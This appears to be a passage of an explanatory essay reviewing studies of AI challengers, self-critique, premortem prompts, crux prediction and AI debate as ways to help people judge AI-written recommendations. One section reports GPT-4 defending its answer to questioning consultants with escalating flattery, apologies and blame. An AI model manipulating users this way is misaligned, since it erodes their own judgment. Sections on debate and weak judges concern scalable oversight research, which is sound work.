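Two Korean experiments tested whether an AI challenger could help a junior colleague disagree with senior ones. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 48 people formed 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could supposedly award the junior extra pay, which gave the junior a reason to agree with them. Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to hire as a contractor, once with and once without a challenger. The challenger, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, questioned the group's majority view about every eight messages.

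Participants were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the challenger took part, and juniors' ratings improved the most. Their mental workload rose slightly but not significantly.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups. Some groups had the same kind of challenger. In others, the junior could also send the challenger private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinions. The seniors didn't know about this option. Juniors with the private channel took part more but felt less safe, and were less satisfied than juniors with the ordinary challenger.

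This result is surprising because the private channel was supposed to protect them. Perhaps it is unpleasant to watch senior colleagues dismiss your own argument as something a machine made up. Because of the channel, the seniors also don't know that a colleague has a genuine doubt.

The two experiments used the same tasks, roles and model, and the larger one may include the 12 groups from the smaller one, so they shouldn't count as two independent successes. Both mainly measured how participants felt. Neither the promotion nor the contract had a correct answer, and the challenger argued against people's opinions instead of an AI recommendation. The results are useful to a department head who wants the depot supervisor to enjoy the meeting, but they don't show whether the meeting is more likely to find the flaw in the memo.

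### Prompts to think again

Some researchers leave out the objections and use only cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept advice. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), these steps risk causing under-reliance and add to people's mental burden, much as Ma's devil's advocate did.

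*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a much larger trial of a similar idea by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization. In the trial, 3,793 British and American adults faced short problems designed to trigger common biases. One group had no AI help, and a second saw direct advice from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. A third, "reflective" group used the same model, instructed to make people think harder instead of giving them answers. A fourth group could choose whether to open the AI's advice.

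In a problem about sunk costs, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Without AI help, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid a large fee than among those who had paid a small one. Direct advice reduced this difference to 16 points, but the reflective version did not reduce it significantly. In another problem, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes and been unlucky. Direct advice reduced the effect of the bad luck on people's next choice from 32 points to 10, a significantly larger reduction than the other AI versions produced.

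Direct advice probably did well because it was right, but it was wrong on a question about magazine subscriptions. The model correctly identified one option as a decoy meant to promote an expensive subscription, then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. The decoy had more influence on people who saw this advice than on people without AI help. A separate challenger might have pointed out the contradiction, but the trial didn't include one.

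People who used the reflective version were more consistent on one pair of moral dilemmas. But only 65% of them finished the survey, compared with 94% of people without AI help, and BIT acknowledges that those who left differed from those who stayed. This could make the reflective version look helpful even if it had no effect. Suppose that 60 in every 100 people would resist a bias with or without help. If 35 of the other 40 leave, then 60 of the remaining 65 resist it, or 92%. The real pattern was surely less extreme, but careless people may well be the first to give up on a chatbot that keeps asking questions.

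*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to the department head's task. Participants worked on office-style projects with AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. They received prompts about the plan's assumptions, "what if" prompts, both, or neither. The researchers scored whether each participant correctly identified if errors were present, so both false alarms and missed errors counted against them.

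People prompted only to consider assumptions had the highest accuracy, followed by those given both kinds of prompt, those given none and those given only the "what if" prompts. This order fits Mitroff and Emshoff's method, which is built on listing assumptions. It offers less support for premortems, although a premortem treats failure as certain and a "what if" question doesn't. Only some of the differences were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the advantage of the assumptions prompt was not uniform once the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

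These prompts leave it to the reader to find the flaw, whereas a good challenger would name it.

### Asking the system to defend its advice

An approver who doubts an AI draft may question the system that wrote it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants who did this while using OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who questioned the model's answers.

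GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, and its defense escalated. It first added statistics and other information to support its original answer. If a consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mixture of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. One reply blamed the consultant for not supplying financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

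Reports of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants. The 244 may include people who never questioned the model, since Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate its answers.

Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. Both criticisms are fair. If several brands were defensible investments, a model that kept its recommendation was not necessarily misleading anyone. The study also recorded how GPT-4 replied without randomly assigning some consultants to question it and others to leave it alone, so we can't determine from it how many consultants made a worse decision because of the replies.

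Newer models may behave differently. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 or another person argued for an answer and a participant decided whether to accept it. Participants knew the other party only as "an advisor". The advisor argued for the correct answer in either two or all four of the introductory rounds, which let the researchers study how its record affected trust in a later round. They dropped six questions on which the model had most often given in to the participant, so the advisor gave in less often than it might have otherwise. The experiment tests a system that argues for its own answer, so it has no separate challenger either.

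Giving in to a challenge is not much better than holding firm if neither response depends on who is right. The approver can then learn only from the content of the reply, just as they can learn only from the content of the objections when an appointed challenger objects to every plan.

That content is likely to be one-sided. Suppose the department head asks the drafting system whether the bus range is reliable. It could truthfully answer that the supplier measured it, that 300 kilometers leaves a 25% margin over the longest route, and that other cities have bought the same model. This would give her three more reasons to approve the memo without prompting her to consider the range in January. She asked for support for the figure, and the earlier conversation already contained the recommendation that the figure supports.

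A separate challenger receives the memo with instructions to find the conditions under which it would fail. Unlike the drafting system, the challenger can report a weakness such as "the supplier tested the range in July" without contradicting its own earlier work. The approver can then compare the case against the memo with the memo's own case. But a challenger that uses the same model and documents as the drafting system may overlook the same things.

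According to Walsh, the researchers recommend separate "judge agents" that criticize the output of other AI systems, and advise people to check facts outside the chat. Both recommendations are sensible given what the researchers saw, but they did not compare consultants who had a judge agent with consultants who didn't. Checking outside the chat is the safer recommendation, because even a persuasive argument from the system can't change the test dates in an appendix.

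### Executives and full drafts

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven papers, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. These mixed results make it risky to assume that a new kind of help, including a challenger, will work just because it sounds sensible.

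Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices. Someone who knows little about reoffending or bus batteries can't easily judge whether an objection is valid, so she may accept or reject it according to how confident it sounds. An experienced transport manager might benefit more from the same objection because she would recognize its importance, or less because she would have thought of it herself.

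In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose a study that would compare an AI recommender with an AI challenger in complex managerial decisions. They expect the challenger to make people consider information more thoroughly but also to increase their mental workload, and they plan to measure decision quality and confidence. The paper presents a theory and a study design but no results.

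Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which executives or officials decide whether to approve full AI-written recommendations, with and without a separate challenger. RiskComp gave groups a yes-or-no prediction, and Ma's recommender named one of three categories. The BCG consultants were professionals working on a realistic business problem, but they had no assigned challenger. The experiment on plans and drafts used longer material and counted errors, but it tested prompts. None of these tasks was much like the department head's. The department head can accept part of a memo, send it back or ask for another month, and a mistake could leave buses stranded.

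The time such an experiment would take may be one reason that nobody has run it. Ma's participants classified 20 news items in about 20 minutes, while an executive might spend an hour on a single draft. Suppose that approvers without a challenger stop 40% of flawed drafts, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60%. They would need nearly 100 reviews of flawed drafts in each condition, or close to 200 hours of executives' time in total. They would need a similar number of reviews of sound drafts to measure how often the challenger led approvers to stop a good recommendation.

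## Tests of AI systems criticizing plans and answers

If a computer can score the work, researchers can test an AI challenger without taking up executives' time. They have a model write a plan, have the same model or another one criticize it, and count the errors before and after the criticism. These tests measure whether the challenger can find the real flaw in machine-written work, but not how people then respond to the challenge.

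### Plans carried out in a simulated kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six language models on planning 100 cooking tasks. For each task, the model wrote a complete sequence of actions, such as picking up a knife or putting lettuce on a cutting board. A program then carried out the plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects, updating its record of each object's location and condition after every step.

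The program counts two kinds of failure. An immediate failure blocks an action, as when the cook tries to slice a lemon without picking up a knife. A latent failure lets the cook carry on but makes the result unsafe, as when the cook slices raw chicken and then chops salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. The program marks the board, and then the vegetables, as contaminated, and reports a failure at the end if the cook has served the vegetables raw.

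The flaw in the bus memo is latent in this sense, because the city could order the buses, install the chargers and run every route through the summer before anything went wrong.

Few of the plans were free of failures. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 17 clean plans out of 100, GPT-5.4 wrote 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11. The other three models, which anyone can download and run, wrote two in total. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans had at least one latent failure.

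Lu and colleagues then tried two remedies. In self-critique, the model reviewed its finished draft once and corrected it. In what they call counterfactual foresight, the model forecast the consequences of each action before adding it to the plan, and changed the action if it predicted a problem. The table shows the average number of failures per plan, with immediate failures before the slash and latent failures after it.

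| Model | Draft alone | Self-critique | Checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.75 / 1.11 | 1.22 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.64 / 1.06 | 1.90 / 0.26 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.97 / 0.50 | 2.27 / 0.74 | 1.08 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.88 / 1.66 | 5.50 / 1.60 | 1.66 / 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.44 / 1.09 | 5.72 / 1.04 | 4.38 / 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4.42 / 1.73 | 4.37 / 1.35 | 4.12 / 1.32 |

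Self-critique cut total failures by 43% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. It helped Qwen slightly but raised total failures by 4% for Llama, 9% for DeepSeek and 22% for Gemini. Lu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't reason well enough to criticize themselves reliably. This doesn't explain the result for Gemini, whose first drafts had the fewest failures.

Gemini's average also obscures a mixed result. Its clean plans increased from 17 to 27 while its total failures rose, so the review must have repaired some plans completely and made others worse. Whether an approver judged the review a success would depend on which of the two they counted.

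Checking each step cut total failures by 72% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude, and it helped all six models. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, however, it beat self-critique almost entirely by reducing immediate failures. GPT-5.4 had slightly fewer latent failures when it checked each step, and Claude had slightly fewer when it reviewed the whole draft. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either method for a latent flaw like the one in the bus memo.

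A further test with GPT-5.4 examined two parts of the step-by-step method separately. When the model only tracked the state of each object, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only checked for safety hazards, its latent failures halved and its immediate failures hardly changed. So tracking objects wasn't enough to reveal latent failures, and the model also had to be told to look for hazards.

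The self-critique prompt also contained such instructions, in a checklist that covered food safety, appliances left on, missing steps and other kinds of failure that the program would later count. A department could give its critic a similar checklist, with an item such as "were these figures measured in the conditions we will face?" But whoever wrote that item would already have thought of most of the problem with the bus memo.

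Trial and error was no substitute for criticism. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct, a method in which a model acts one step at a time and sees each result, immediate failures almost disappeared. Latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan, because the model gets no warning when a board is contaminated and its extra actions create more chances to spread the contamination. A pilot project can mislead in the same way. If a trial bus completes every route in July, the department still doesn't know how it will perform in January.

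SIMMER comes close to measuring whether criticism improves a draft, but it doesn't provide a detection rate. Lu and colleagues counted the failures left in the revised plans, not the objections that led to the revisions. A critique that named two real failures and five imaginary ones could get the same score as one that named only the two real ones. GPT-5.4 also helped write the kitchen's rules, which people then corrected, so comparisons between it and the other models need some caution. Comparing a model with itself before and after criticism avoids most of this problem.

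### A critic with a list of past mistakes

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a critic for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. The critic uses a list of past mistakes by agents to review a plan before the agent acts on it.

To make the list, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt many practice questions three times each and kept those it got right at least once and wrong at least once. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts and described the planning mistakes that distinguished the failures. After merging duplicates and removing very narrow items by hand, the researchers had three types of mistake: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources superficially. The critic also reviews any new plan the agent writes if it gets stuck later.

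One task was to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, the agent planned to retrieve an image of the site's banner from an internet archive. The critic objected that the agent's web tool could not retrieve images. The agent switched to reading the archived page's source code and found the answer three steps later. This would count as finding a flaw under the strict definition used for the bus memo, because the critic stated exactly what would fail and the agent could check it.

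The main test used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing, fact checking and several steps of reasoning. The table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, converted from percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No critic | 76 (46%) |
| Ordinary self-critique | 82 (50%) |
| PreFlect without the list of mistakes | 83 (50%) |
| PreFlect without new plans along the way | 85 (52%) |
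| Full PreFlect | 96 (58%) |

The full system solved 20 more tasks than the agent with no critic and cost only about 18% more to run. Without the list of past mistakes, the gain shrank to seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance when comparing single runs on 165 tasks. The test is therefore little evidence that criticism helps when the critic has no such list.

On 100 factual questions, the same model's correct answers rose from 72 to 83 with PreFlect, but its wrong answers fell only from 16 to 15. Most of the gain came from questions the agent had left unanswered. The critic seems to have helped more by making the agent search longer than by removing errors. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong answers fell from 18 to 13, which is closer to what an approver wants from a critic.

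The critic reported a serious defect in 74% of the plans it reviewed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that most plans neglect important constraints. But the agent with no critic solved 46% of the tasks and failed on 54%. If both the 74% and the 54% described the same plans, at least 20 of every 100 plans would have worked despite the critic's objection. The two sets of plans differ somewhat, because the critic also reviewed new plans from agents that were already in trouble. Still, a critic that objects to three plans in four gives an approver little help in choosing which ones to examine. The main results don't include a check of whether the objections were right.

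### A premortem for a language model

Anyone can ask a language model for a premortem by adding a sentence or two to a prompt. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether such additions improve forecasts. In their first study, four models from 2024 gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company would declare bankruptcy before the end of the year. The answers became known only after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked for a forecast, and 37 other prompts each added to it or changed it in one way.

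The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so they were only slightly better than that.

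The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, the sixth-best result of the 37. Asking for pros and cons improved it by 0.009 and self-critique by 0.004. None of these three differences was statistically significant. Only two prompts had clear effects, and both made the forecasts worse. One asked the model to reason with Bayes' rule. The other, "Propose-Evaluate-Select", worsened the score by 0.033, which shows that telling a model to evaluate its own ideas can make its forecasts worse.

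The published p-value for the premortem is 0.774 after a correction for the number of prompts, but Schoenegger and colleagues appear to have applied the correction twice. The test statistic they report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected once. None of these values is significant. The same figures imply a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.019 to a deterioration of about 0.003, so the premortem may have helped a little but probably not much.

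The premortem also didn't make the models' forecasts more cautious. They were on average 15.4 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 points with the control prompt. Premortems lowered confidence in the experiments with people, but the results aren't directly comparable because those people were judging a plan and the models were forecasting outside events. Most of the other added instructions also moved the models' forecasts farther from 50%, so the change may have little to do with imagining failure.

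### Predicting what a forecast depends on

An approver could ask an AI system which facts its recommendation depends on before questioning the recommendation. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which facts those are. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

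The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus about 30 times each. A model then compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed. Separately, a model that hadn't seen the forecasts tried to predict what those questions would be.

For the Metaculus events, the predicting model received 11 different prompts. One, a devil's advocacy prompt, told the model to argue for a high probability, attack its own arguments, and identify the facts on which the two cases differed. Another, a premortem, told it to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first as too high and then as too low, and to ask which facts the consensus had missed. Reber and colleagues pooled the answers to all 11 prompts, so their results don't show how the premortem compared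 with the other prompts.

They then took 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes for each game or event, and software grouped the ones that asked about the same fact. Only 13.4% of the groups for the basketball games contained both kinds. For comparison, the researchers kept the groups but shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" at random. If there are N cruxes in total and n of them are predicted, a group of c cruxes will contain both kinds after a shuffle with probability

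1 − [C(n, c) + C(N − n, c)] / C(N, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. With 25 cruxes of each kind, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing one of each. Averaged over all the groups and games, the shuffled figure was 39.2%, about three times the real one. For the Metaculus events, the real overlap was 39.9% and the shuffled one 70.9%.

Reber and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than a random shuffle, but the shuffle is a high standard. It shows how much overlap to expect if the predicted cruxes were indistinguishable from the discovered ones. The result means that the models predicted different questions from the ones that later divided their forecasts. The predicted questions could still be sensible, and the researchers say that many of them may bear on the outcome.

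One Metaculus question was whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy. The predicted cruxes were general, such as whether the airline would keep enough cash. The discovered ones included the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and a score that measures Frontier's bankruptcy risk. The forecasting system had found both facts on the web, but the predicting model had only the question's text.

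Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because in the basketball test the predicting model had every scouting report that the forecasts used. Asking it for more specific questions left the overlap at about 17%. Changing models didn't solve the problem either. The real overlap was below the shuffled one for every pairing of the three models tried as the predictor with the three tried for comparing the forecasts.

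Reber and colleagues also describe CruxBench, a test that scores a question by how much its answer moves a prediction market. Even the strongest of eight models named questions whose answers moved the market rather little, scoring 0.016 bits of information. A baseline that picked the time of the answer at random scored 0.007, and the best possible timing, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.129.

These results suggest that an approver would learn more from comparing several independent drafts than from asking for a list of key assumptions. If the city's AI system wrote nine bus memos and searched the web afresh for each, one might cite a winter range of 200 kilometers. Its disagreement with the other eight would show the department head which figure to check. But this method can't find a mistake that every draft makes. If all nine relied on the supplier's brochure, they would agree on 300 kilometers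 and the range would never appear as a crux.

### What the draft leaves out

A critic of the bus memo faces the same limit if the department sends it only the main text. Suppose two suppliers' buses each travel 300 kilometers per charge in the supplier's own test, but one supplier tested in July and the other in January. The main text would be identical for both because it gives the range without the date. A critic reading only that text could not tell the two cases apart, however intelligent it was.

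The critic can still produce a question about when the supplier measured the range, and a good critic probably would. But the question helps only if it leads somebody to open the appendix, because the critic would be equally likely to produce it for either supplier. The question therefore doesn't make the flaw more probable, just as an appointed challenger's objection doesn't if she objects to every plan.

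With the appendix, the critic can compare two documents instead of guessing what might be wrong. The PreFlect critic had a similar advantage when it objected to the plan to retrieve an image, because it knew what the agent's tools could do.

A critic with access to the appendix may still miss the dates. It also has more material to misread and more chances to raise objections that don't matter.

### False objections and shared errors

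To measure false objections, researchers need documents with known errors and a count of every objection the critic raises. Guijin Son and colleagues did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). They collected 83 published scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and asked language models to find the errors.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so it reported about 15 other problems for each known error it found. If the department head needed five minutes to check each reported problem, she would spend about 80 minutes for every known error, more than the hour she has for the whole memo.

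Some of those 15 may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, so 6.1% probably understates the model's accuracy. Scientific papers are also harder to check than a memo about buses, and o3 dates from spring 2025, so a current model might do much better. The test is still useful for an organization to copy, because it shows how far the share of errors a critic finds can differ from the share of its objections that are right.

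A second problem is that the critic may make the same mistake as the system that wrote the draft. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies.

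The SIMMER results are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues found that all six models had similar distributions of immediate failures, which suggests that a critic from another company won't necessarily catch errors that the first model misses. This is weaker evidence, because two models can make the same kinds of mistake on different tasks.

Shared errors limit what extra critics can add. Let s be the share of flaws that come from a belief the critics hold too, and assume that they never notice those. If each critic independently finds a proportion d of the remaining flaws, k critics together find

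(1 − s)[1 − (1 − d)ᵏ]

of all the flaws. With d at 0.6 and no shared errors, one critic finds 60% of the flaws and two find 84%. If half of the flaws come from shared beliefs, one critic finds 30% and two find 42%, and no number of critics can find more than 50%. False objections don't have the same ceiling, so a third or fourth critic may mostly lengthen the list that the department head has to check.

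To estimate s for its own drafts, an organization could collect drafts with known flaws, some written by its critic model and some by other models, and compare how often the critic finds the flaw in each group. The flaws in both groups would have to be about equally hard to find, because a stronger model probably leaves fewer obvious ones.

### Two models arguing before a judge

AI debate is the closest counterpart of dialectical inquiry. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The judge hears the best case for each side, as in Mason's debate at RMK Abrasives, but unlike Mason, researchers usually choose questions with a correct answer so they can count how often the judge gets it right. They hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one against an opponent who knows the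 material equally well.

The best-known results with human judges come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. The models could quote from the text, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. When language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

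Part of this gain must come from the quotations, which showed the judges parts of a text they couldn't otherwise see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues examined a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with language models as judges. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

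Debate did beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right, on every task tested. Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because half of its judges hear only the case for a wrong answer. An approver who reads only an AI draft is in a similar position, although a better drafting system's recommendation would be right more than half the time.

Having one model imagine both sides of a debate seems to add very little. Schoenegger and colleagues included a simulated debate among their 37 forecasting prompts, and it improved the Brier score by 0.003, which was not significant. The models had no opponent with different information and no judge other than themselves.

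For the bus memo, a debate could help if both models had the appendix and the department head could check their quotations. The model arguing against the purchase would have a reason to search the appendix for anything damaging, and she could confirm a quoted test date in a minute. If the supplier had omitted the dates, both models could argue about the range only in general terms, and she might side with the more fluent one.

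The choice of opposite answers can also limit a debate, much as Simko warned about counterplans. If one model argues for approving the memo and the other for rejecting it, neither case requires working out how the city could order 20 buses now, or borrow one and run it on the longest route in January.
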